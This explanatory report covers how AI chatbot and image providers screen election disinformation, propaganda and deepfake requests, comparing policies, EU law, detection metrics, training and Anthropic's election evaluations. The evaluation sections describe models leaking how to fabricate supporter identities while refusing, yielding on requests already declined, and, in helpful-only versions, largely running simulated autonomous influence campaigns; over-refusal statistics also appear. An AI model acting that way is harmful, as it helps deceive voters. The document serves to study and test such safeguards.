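# Screening Language Models for Disinformation, Propaganda and Deepfake Requests

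## Where the checks sit and what the main words mean

Companies that run public chatbots and image generators screen both users' requests and the systems' outputs. Part of that screening concerns political deception, such as fake news sites, invented voters, false voting dates and fabricated photographs of ballot fraud. These systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write an answer to whatever a user types (the "prompt"). The company adds several checks around the model, some automatic and some carried out by people, and they do not all use the same information.

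A user might ask a chatbot for 200 short social media posts against a county school bond, each in the voice of a different fictional local voter with a name, a job and a neighbourhood. A typical system can act on this request in six places.

The usage policy is the provider's published rules on what its models may be used for. It sets what the later checks try to enforce but does not itself screen requests. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) rules out mass campaign messaging for or against a ballot measure and deception about the origin of AI content. A guard classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not under a list of categories, then checks what the user typed. Depending on the label, the system can block the request, send it to a human reviewer or, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes, add instructions that steer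 the model's answer.

If the request gets through, the model receives the whole conversation and the operator's standing instructions. It can write the posts, refuse all or part of the task, or do something in between, such as setting out the arguments against the bond without inventing residents. Another guard classifier checks the finished answer, which may reveal more than the prompt did. This classifier can withhold the answer before the user sees it.

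The system's output may carry a watermark, which is a hidden statistical or visual pattern, or provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made. Either mark lets someone recognise the output later but does not block it. Account review covers evidence that no single exchange contains, such as activity across many conversations or several accounts, unusual spikes in activity, and tips from outside. Staff and software can warn the user, restrict the account or close it.

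That order is a simplification. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each for one kind of harm. Images go through a longer series of checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes one check on the wording before any image exists, another on everything that goes into the image generator, and a last one on the finished picture, which also carries a watermark and metadata. Developers who build an app on another company's model have more control. OpenAI offers them a moderation model that scores prompts and answers, and they decide whether to filter, review or act against an account. Some models reach users with very few of these checks. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama has a policy against creating or promoting disinformation. But people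 can download Llama, and on a user's own machine the only safeguards left are the policy and the model's training.

The model's own decision has become less of a choice between answering and refusing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, training focused on refusals can make a model brittle when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI's alternative, "safe completions", trains the model to keep its answer safe instead of sorting users by intent.

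Text is harder to mark than a photograph because copied and pasted text can't carry signed metadata the way an image file can. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, therefore accepts a watermark alone for plain text and exempts very short text even from that. It mentions a threshold of 200 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The chatbot produces the 200 posts as one long answer, far above the threshold, but they appear separately on social media, where each is well under it.

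Account review is the broadest check, but it happens largely after the fact, and closing an account does not remove posts that are already online. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was, before banning the accounts. Most flags do not lead to a ban. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked answer as the usual response, with bans for egregious behaviour. Users can appeal, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

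### Two election years

Many of these rules and checks were in place by 2024, the first big election year in which generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) was widely available. Experts had expected the US presidential race to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). OpenAI (2024) began that year with a ban on applications for political campaigning and lobbying, saying it did not yet know how persuasive its tools might be. It also banned chatbots that pose as real candidates and applications that discourage people from voting. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* described similar rules, along with automated systems that looked for misinformation and influence operations, and a human review before any suspension.

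OpenAI counts 2026, the year of the November midterms in the United States, as the second major election year of the generative AI period. OpenAI's election statement now allowed campaigns to use ChatGPT for briefings, translation and everyday writing, though Bernard pointed out that the formal policy still banned political campaigning outright. ChatGPT's images now carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that no US federal law governs the use of AI in elections, so much still depended on the companies' own rules. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the cycle, had won the Senate race in Texas.

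### The vocabulary

Researchers have never quite agreed on what "misinformation" and "disinformation" mean. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode, who remarked in 2020 that defining the two terms consistently had long been a challenge.

Misinformation, in its broad sense, is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. A neighbour who misremembers and posts that the polls close at nine, when they close at eight, has spread misinformation. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. The same post would be disinformation if it came from a campaign worker who knew the right closing time and wanted the other side's voters to arrive late.

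Many authors use "misinformation" only for falsehoods spread without bad intent. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) does this in a grid that sorts information by whether it is true and whether the intent is good or bad, using terms that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan made prominent in 2017. The grid also includes "mal-information", which is true information used to do harm, such as a home address posted to invite harassment. The narrow sense of "misinformation" is hard to apply in screening because a classifier has the text but not the intent. A mistaken neighbour and a dishonest campaign worker can type the same sentence, so it helps to have one word that covers both.

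Propaganda is communication designed to move an audience towards a political aim, and it can be true. A party leaflet that correctly says a bond will add $90 a year to the average tax bill, next to a picture of a worried pensioner, is still propaganda. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) similarly contrasts disinformation, which is usually discussed as a question of fake or real, with propaganda, which selects facts and works through rhetoric and emotion. The line between the two is blurry, since a leaflet that lists only the three years in which crime rose may mislead even though every figure is right. Some definitions are harsher. NATO's, reproduced in *Modeling the Impact of NATO Policy Actions on Taliban Disinformation Campaigns* (2025), makes manipulation part of the meaning and associates propaganda with long campaigns by states.

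An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, for example through fake personas or fake news outlets. A leaflet with the party's name on it is open propaganda, but the party is running an influence operation if it attributes the same words to fifty fake residents, even though the $90 figure is still correct. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists the usual methods as fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent Iranian attempt that involved almost 100 fabricated news stories attributed to seven invented reporters. The 200 posts belong in this category too, even if everything in them about the bond is accurate.

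A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that would falsely appear authentic. The term doesn't cover text. EU law has required professional users of AI to label deepfakes since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), content can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive, and the person it depicts can be invented, as long as they are plausible. A realistic AI portrait for one of the 200 voters would therefore count as a deepfake, but the post beneath it would not. The Commission's examples of content that isn't a deepfake include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

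Synthetic political content, the widest term, means text or media about politics that AI produced wholly or partly, whether or not it deceives. If a campaign makes a cartoon of the mayor with an image generator and labels it as AI-generated, the cartoon is synthetic political content but not a deepfake. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found many cases in which people used AI to shape how others saw politicians and events without deceiving anyone, while fact-checkers and officials in both places had built much of their defence around deepfakes.

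### Forbidden, deceptive or machine-written

Discussions of "detecting AI disinformation" often conflate three questions: whether the request breaks the provider's rules, whether the content is false or manipulative, and whether a machine wrote the text. Answering the first requires the policy and the request. The second depends on facts and context, including who is really speaking, and the third depends on where the words came from.

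A request can break a provider's rules without involving deception. For example, a campaign that asks for 200 accurate messages praising its candidate, to send under its own name, breaks OpenAI's rule on mass campaign messaging. A permitted request can also produce misinformation, as when someone asks in good faith when the polls close and the model gives the wrong hour.

Authorship settles neither matter, as examples of each combination show:

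| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-written** | 200 posts in the voices of voters who do not exist | A candidate's speech, translated by a chatbot and published under the candidate's name |
| **Human-written** | Scholars' articles, copied onto a sham institute's website under the wrong names | A resident's signed letter to the local paper |

The copied articles come from a real case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts, very likely Russian, that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operation therefore fills both deceptive cells, with machine-written posts in one and copied articles in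 the other.

An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. Applied to that table, even a perfect detector would pass the stolen articles, because people wrote them, and might well flag the candidate's translated speech. EU law makes some allowance for this. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but the European Commission explains that the duty does not apply where a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

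The provider hardly needs a detector of AI-generated text when a request comes in, because its own model has just written the answer. Authorship is harder to establish later, when a newspaper editor or social media platform has only the text.

### Four numbers for judging a check

A check can miss harmful items or flag harmless ones. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the check catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

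In this example, more than a third of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 5%, and with the same classifier that share grows as harmful messages become rarer. Ordinary political questions are also common. Bode and Groome report an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University in which politics made up between 5 and 18% of chatbot queries, and people mostly wanted plain facts.

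Recall also has a weakness, because someone must first decide what counts as harmful. In its image tests, OpenAI left that decision to a grading model and took the consensus of ten judgements. It defined combined recall as the share of violating images that either the prompt check or the image check caught. This calculation leaves out any violating image that the grader wrongly passed.

The same measures apply to AI-text detectors, with "machine-written" in place of "harmful", so a false positive is a person's own writing that the detector labels machine-written. These detectors usually give a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower cut-off catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

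AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of cut-off. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every cut-off, and the area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in five of the six machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Because AUROC covers every cut-off, including those at which the detector would flag half of all human writers, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch little machine text at a false positive rate that an editor could accept.

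## What counts as a deepfake or propaganda request

The usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, ban specific acts, such as posing as a candidate, inventing voters or giving people the wrong polling date. None of the policies has a category for "deepfake" or "propaganda". The companies allow a good deal of propaganda, and one may allow a request that another forbids.

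### OpenAI's ban on scaled campaigning

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits "political campaigning" to making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The message can be text, sound or pictures, and the advocacy can be open or implied.

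Campaigns may use ChatGPT to write internal memos and briefings, plan events, summarise polls and public records, and analyse their own data. They may also use it to draft or edit a speech that a person will deliver. Forbidden uses include campaign emails, text messages and robocalls (automated phone calls), social media posts and comments, personalised adverts, and public chatbots that talk to voters. Users may not ask ChatGPT to decide which voter should get which message, or to produce fake endorsements, testimonials or voter letters.

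OpenAI forbids the campaign against the school bond from using its models to write one version of its appeal for renters and another for retired homeowners, even if a staff member reads every message before it goes out. It advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale, or automates their distribution. The restriction applies to every user, so it covers a lone resident who wants the 200 posts as well as a registered committee.

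The company gives no number for "scaled". Its list of banned content includes posts and comments but sets no minimum, while OpenAI's election statement allows campaigns to use the tools for "everyday writing". A single Facebook post supporting a friend's run for the school board could fit either description.

OpenAI was worried about the volume of generated content well before it released ChatGPT. In February 2021, it clarified that developers could not build tweet and Instagram generators, according to the change log in its usage policies. Kim Malfacini, who helped create the later rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools, but that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes the interview. The company now says it restricts this use because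 the public, civil society and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

### How Anthropic narrowed its rules

Anthropic began with a much broader ban. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June that year, prohibited promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", soliciting votes or donations, and lobbying, including attempts to sway public opinion on specific legislation. Because the ban extended to issues and positions, it covered a resident's letter in favour of a bike lane as well as a presidential campaign's adverts. Claude produced only text, as Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) pointed out, so Anthropic needed no such rule for deepfakes.

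The blanket ban ended on 15 September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company had thought the ban appropriate while the risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes were unknown, and that it still took those risks seriously. But users had reported that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic replaced the ban with prohibitions on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or involve voter and campaign targeting.

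The targeting rule, which barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", lasted about 14 months. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the version in force since 12 November 2026 no longer contains it. The midterms were nine days earlier, so the rule applied throughout that campaign.

The provisions on deception became more detailed at the same time. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Its *Usage Policy* now has a single section on deceptive campaigns, both commercial and political. The section prohibits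 fake people and outlets that mislead the public about who is speaking or how many people agree. It also prohibits hiding who paid for a message meant to influence opinion, setting up websites that pose as independent sources so that search engines or chatbots repeat their claims, and building or selling tools for such campaigns.

A high volume of messages does not by itself make a request propaganda. Anthropic singles out mass automated calls and messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore both forbid the 200 posts by invented residents. But 200 accurate messages sent openly in the campaign's own name would break only OpenAI's rules.

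Anthropic also lowered the threshold for acting against a user. In 2024 it penalized users only after learning of a violation. It can now act on a suspicion, though the response may be as mild as a warning.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Intent matters most in Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Four of its five rules on misleading activity apply only to things done "in order to deceive", and Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is large enough. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), now published under the name SpaceXSI, has no clause on elections, though several of its general bans could apply to political deception. Bernard compared the companies' midterm plans in June 2026 and found little from Meta or Microsoft about their own AI products.

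| Provider | Deception in general | Elections and campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Bans undisclosed impersonation, and passing AI output off as purely human work, if the aim is to deceive | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes if the aim is to deceive; no ban on campaigning |
| Meta | Bans creating or promoting disinformation with Llama | Rules for its social media platforms; Bernard found nothing on election safeguards for its AI models |
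| xAI (SpaceXSI) | Bans deceptive impersonation, showing a person in a false light, fabricated endorsements and fake accounts | No clause; Bernard cites a report that its chatbot readily endorses candidates |
| Microsoft | Made commitments on political deepfakes before the 2024 elections | Bernard found no update for 2026 |

Some smaller companies say more about elections than these four do. ElevenLabs, Mistral and Snap have policies specifically for elections, and the AI search company Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns.

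### What a single prompt can show

Six tests recur in these rules: whether the content is false, whether it misleads people about its origin, whether it impersonates someone, how many messages there are, whether they target particular voters, and whether they interfere with voting. A model or classifier that sees only one prompt can apply some of these tests far more reliably than others.

Scale is the easiest feature to detect. A request for 200 posts states the number, so a classifier can identify it without knowing anything about the bond. The prompt doesn't show how many people a message will reach, though, and a campaign can send a single text to a million phones. Targeting is often visible too, because the user has to describe an audience to get a message tailored to it. A prompt that includes a spreadsheet of names, ages and party registrations almost certainly involves targeting.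 But a campaign can also ask for one general message and choose the recipients with other software.

Impersonation prompts usually identify the person to be imitated but not the user's relationship to that person. A senator's speechwriter and an impostor may both ask for a statement in the senator's voice, but only the speechwriter has permission.

A request to interfere with voting is obvious when the user states the aim, for instance by asking for a notice that will keep students away from the polls. Otherwise, whether a request counts as interference depends on local facts. A flyer that says polls close at seven o'clock can be correct in one county but cause people in another to miss the vote. Other political claims can be hard to judge for the same reason. A model can recognise a famous hoax, but many claims concern local records or last week's events, which the model may have no information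 about.

Deception about origin is the hardest kind to judge because it usually happens after the model has answered, when the user decides whose name to put on a letter and whether to disclose who paid for it. The deception is sometimes evident in the prompt, as when a user asks for posts that sound as though ordinary residents wrote them, but an honest ghostwriting request can be worded almost the same way.

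A ban on messaging at scale is easier to enforce through screening than a ban on deceptive messaging. To detect deception, a provider has to rely on what users volunteer about their purposes, on outside facts, or on patterns that appear only across many conversations.

### The legal definition of a deepfake

The EU's AI Act defines "deep fake", a term the providers avoid. Article 3(60) describes it as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

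The list of media leaves out text, so even a convincing forged press release is not a deep fake under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines include invented people if they are plausible, although the word "existing" might seem to exclude them.

The Act requires disclosure for most deepfakes and does not ban them. Article 50 divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic output, including text, so that software can recognise it. Deployers who publish a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure can be lighter so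 that it doesn't spoil the work.

Article 50 also has a separate labelling rule for text on matters of public interest, with an exception for text that a human has reviewed and someone is editorially responsible for. A newspaper that has an editor check an AI-written report on the bond can print it without a label, but a website that publishes the same report automatically has to label it. The chatbot's answer may be identical in both cases, so it's impossible to tell from the prompt or the output whether a label is necessary.

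Anthropic used to impose a similar requirement by contract. Its 2024 policy treated automatically generated media content as a high-risk use that required disclosure and, in many cases, human review. Rijo reports that such content is no longer on the high-risk list, so publishers who use Claude in the EU now have only the legal duty.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the start of Article 50 at 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT explains. Only the duty to add machine-readable marking was delayed. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer systems had to mark their output from the first day. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the duties to disclose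 deepfakes and chatbots had no grace period. All of these duties therefore apply as of December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, which adds that content published before the rules began does not need a label.

For sexual deepfakes, the EU now goes beyond requiring disclosure. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes a ban, in force since 2 December, on "nudification" applications and on systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Omnibus added no comparable ban for a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe. Unless another law forbids the video, its maker's duty under Article 50 is to label it.

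### Six hard cases

A comedian asks for a mock press release, labeled as satire, in which a real senator proposes a tax on barbecues. The text is false and uses the senator's name, so two tests count against it. Nobody is likely to believe it while the label stays on, but anyone who reposts it can crop the label out. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its rule on impersonation. Google objects to impersonation only if it is undisclosed and meant to deceive. OpenAI has no written exemption for satire. It prohibits using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which leaves room for a press release or a cartoon but may not allow a lifelike video. SpaceXSI's policy is the strictest on paper, because it bans showing a person in a false light and doesn't mention satire. Read literally, that could cover the barbecue press release,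 though the company may well not intend it to.

The one-sided op-ed is an easier case. A resident wants 700 words in favour of the bond and asks the model to leave out what it will cost. Anthropic's 2024 rules prohibited this because the article promotes a position. Its present rules allow it unless the omission makes the piece misleading, which is a matter of degree, since almost every op-ed leaves something out. For OpenAI, one signed article looks more like everyday writing than scaled messaging. The request could still be part of a deceptive campaign, for example if a construction company is secretly paying the resident. Anthropic forbids such hidden sponsorship, but the resident has no reason to mention the payment in the prompt.

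OpenAI's and Anthropic's current rules both allow drafting a speech for a candidate, and OpenAI lists it among the permitted uses. The companies differ on a likely next request, which is to turn the speech into twelve text messages for twelve groups of voters. OpenAI prohibits this even if a person checks each message. Anthropic has had no general rule against it since 12 November, provided that the messages are accurate and their origin is disclosed.

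In the fourth case, a novelist asks for a letter to the editor from an invented voter who is furious about a school bond. The rules on fake personas describe invented voters like this one, and OpenAI's list of prohibited items includes "fake voter letters". But a letter printed in a novel misleads no one about its origin and isn't campaign messaging, and Anthropic's exemption for disclosed fiction expressly covers it. The same letter would work just as well in a real newspaper, though, and the model has only the user's word that there is a novel. The rest of the request offers some evidence, since one letter that fits a plot and a fictional town is more credible as fiction than forty letters about a real measure on next month's ballot.

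Fact-checkers in training need false examples, so a newsroom might request fifty untrue headlines about the bond, each with a note on what is wrong with it. The falsity test flags all fifty. Google's exceptions for educational and scientific purposes could cover the request, and OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to its rules case by case. In 2024, Anthropic prohibited users from creating *and* disseminating misleading information about a group, entity or person. Its current rule prohibits creating *or* disseminating it, so the rule can cover an example that never leaves the classroom, and the exemption for parody, satire and fiction doesn't mention teaching material. A sensible reviewer would probably decide that a headline with its correction attached is not deceptive. Llama's ban on creating disinformation would not cover the headlines either, if disinformation requires an intent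 to deceive. If someone shared the headlines without the notes, though, they would be ordinary misinformation.

The last case is a post that is true but misleading: "The Elm Street polling place will be closed on Tuesday." Tuesday is election day, and the post omits that the county has moved the polling place to the school across the road. Checking the post against the public record will not flag it. Anthropic's rules apply because they cover misleading as well as false information about voting procedures. OpenAI's ban on demobilization does not depend on whether a statement is true. Google would need to establish that the user meant to deceive, and SpaceXSI has only general language about misrepresenting information. To apply any of these rules, a provider has to know about the move, and probably also whether the user knows about it.

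### The argument over broad and narrow rules

The free-speech case for narrow rules is that political argument deserves more freedom than most speech, and that a broad ban mainly restricts people who have done nothing wrong. The complaints that led Anthropic to drop its blanket ban came from users working on research, education and political writing. A volunteer running for the school board often can't hire copywriters if a chatbot refuses to help, as a well-funded campaign can.

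Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. That is one violation for roughly 250 election conversations, so even a small rate of wrongful blocking would affect more legitimate users than rule-breakers. The number of violations is a poor guide to harm, however, because one conversation can produce 200 posts.

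The companies also have commercial and political reasons to avoid refusing. Bernard writes that the American right has attacked AI models as biased against conservatives, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model in their tests for bias. Bernard doubts that such refusals are evidence of bias.

Defenders of broad rules start from uncertainty, as OpenAI did in 2024. If AI-written messages turn out to be very persuasive, a company that changes its policy after an election can't undo their effect on the result. Personalised messages can also do damage without containing anything false. When every household gets a different argument, opponents and reporters can't easily see what the campaign is telling people, so they can't answer it. A provider can often recognise a request for mass messaging when it arrives, but it may learn of a deception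 only after the posts are online.

A broad rule has these advantages only if the provider enforces it, because an unenforced rule restrains only the campaigns that choose to follow it. The Mozilla Foundation reported that an ordinary paid ChatGPT account produced personalised campaign adverts within about five minutes while OpenAI's ban was in place.

Narrow rules also have a free-speech drawback, because a company enforcing a ban on misleading political content has to judge which political claims are misleading. Limiting the number of messages requires no such judgment. Someone who distrusts technology companies as judges of political truth might therefore prefer OpenAI's restriction on scale, even though it forbids more, because it applies equally to true and false messages and to every party. But it also prevents an honest campaign from sending a thousand accurate messages, each tailored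 to one voter. Forbidding that makes sense only if such persuasion is harmful in itself, and OpenAI's stated reason, that society needs time to adapt, becomes less convincing with each election.

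## How a model is trained to refuse, and how often it does

Companies write their usage policies for people, and a model does not normally consult those policies when answering a request. How it handles a request for 200 invented voters depends mostly on its training, plus some instructions the company adds when it puts the model into a product.

### From a written rule to behaviour

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, including a list of fake letters from voters. Developers therefore train it further on example requests paired with the kind of answer they want. If a request asks for 200 posts from invented residents who oppose a school bond, the example answer might decline to invent residents and offer a summary of the arguments against the bond. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like this one more likely. The examples also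 need to include full answers to similar-looking requests that the rules allow, such as a speech for a candidate. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions an election.

Nobody can write an example for every request, so developers also use rewards. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model scores them, often using a document that describes how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model. In what it calls character training, Anthropic rewards answers that reflect certain values and traits. Since early 2024, it has trained Claude on traits meant to make it politically even-handed, one of which is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly alter people's views.

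The rewards also determine how cautious the model becomes. Suppose a grader takes off nine points when the model helps with a harmful request and one point when it refuses a legitimate one. If the chance that a request is harmful is *p*, helping loses 9*p* points on average and refusing loses 1 − *p*. Refusing is therefore better when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%. Actual training is messier, but a developer who punishes harmful answers more heavily will generally get more refusals of legitimate requests too.

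Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train that reasoning too. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a method for this called "deliberative alignment". The model learns from examples in which the reasoning cites the relevant part of a written policy and applies it to the request. Developers then reinforce this habit by rewarding answers that comply with the policy. After training, the model can recall the rules without having them in the prompt. This should help most with requests that only look like forbidden ones. A model that reasons through the novelist's request for an angry letter can weigh the signs that it is fiction, while a model that reacted quickly to the words "fake voter letter" would refuse.

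The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, comes last. On Claude.ai, it explicitly instructs the model to be politically neutral. A company can rewrite a system prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, which helps when a policy changes after training, as Anthropic's did nine days after the midterms. Anthropic has found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference, though the company doesn't consider it foolproof.

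Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives an idea of how much a system prompt can change a model's answers. The company tested harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the one from Claude.ai. The share of legitimate requests it refused also rose, from zero to 0.34%. Developers who build Claude into their own software don't get the Claude.ai system prompt and have to write their own.

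### Between full help and refusal

A model can write all 200 posts or decline outright. It can also do part of the job, such as drafting the arguments without the invented residents, or offer a substitute, such as one letter for the user to sign. With safe completions, OpenAI is trying to get more of these intermediate answers.

In Anthropic's election tests, Fable 5.1 often helped with part of a request and refused the rest. When a simulated user asked for a novel scene involving a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model engaged with the scene but declined to write the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. In a test involving a social media campaign, it helped with the messages but would not draw up the coordinated posting schedule or fill in the account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent voters.

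A refusal can still help the person it is meant to stop. One simulated user repeatedly rephrased a request for a roster of supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept declining, but in its refusals it described how someone could construct such a roster. Anthropic's reviewers noted that this description could save a user some of the work.

### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's tests of April 2026 used 600 single prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. They paired 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or civic engagement resources. The model had to decline the harmful requests and help with the others. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600 prompts.

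Because of the pairing, a model can't score well by always refusing or always complying, since either would get it 50%. Even a model with a perfect score may sometimes fail. By a common rule of thumb, if a test of *n* prompts produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 harmful prompts. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

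Long conversations were harder. Anthropic simulated influence operations in which the user worked towards the goal step by step, using the tactics of real operators. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic adds that the deployed models have extra monitoring and a system prompt.

By September, Anthropic was reporting harmful answers and refusals of legitimate prompts as separate errors. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to all but one of the 300 harmful election prompts (99.67%) and refused none of the legitimate ones. With the Claude.ai system prompt, it made neither kind of error.

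Fable 5.1 performed about as well as earlier models on multi-turn election conversations. Anthropic had introduced a new set of these conversations in July, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. For each one, policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 90% of conversations without the system prompt and 88% with it. The other recent Claude models scored between 87% and 93%. The margins of error were four to six percentage points, so the test barely distinguishes these models. It also gives no clear evidence that the system prompt helps in these conversations, although the same prompt had prevented most failures on single harmful requests.

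The September tests also included a new set of influence-operation conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. The simulated users asked for, among other things, networks of fake citizens to use on live platforms, versions of a state's preferred story for new audiences, and profiles of dissidents. They revealed the deception gradually, and many of their requests looked like ordinary office work, such as debugging code or sorting posts. Partial help towards a harmful goal counted as a failure.

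In the multi-turn tests, reviewers noticed two recurring weaknesses in Fable 5.1. It sometimes helped before establishing the user's purpose, and it sometimes gave in on requests it had already declined. Helping too early is hard to avoid when the user reveals the purpose late. For example, a table of 50 names, ages and occupations is harmless in the second message, but the model has already produced it when the user explains in the sixth that these people will be commenting on a ballot measure.

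### Campaigns that a model runs by itself

In all of these tests, a person, or a model playing one, makes one request after another. Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from beginning to end without human prompting. According to a summary of the method in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model had the tools of a simulated social media platform, where it faced moderation and opponents who argued back. One of the two scenarios was a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting.

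Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task with their normal training and safeguards in place. To measure what the models could do, the company also tested "helpful-only" versions, which had much less training to refuse, without those safeguards. Of these, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

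The later results are mixed. In July, on an updated version of the test, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below what it would need to run an operation autonomously, and the fully trained model still refused. In September, the helpful-only version of Fable 5.1 reached the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer measures differences in ability, and because the targets were simulated, so nobody knows whether the campaign would have worked on people. In July, limited ability offered some protection even if refusal failed, but by September Anthropic could no longer be sure that it did.

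### Tests by outside researchers

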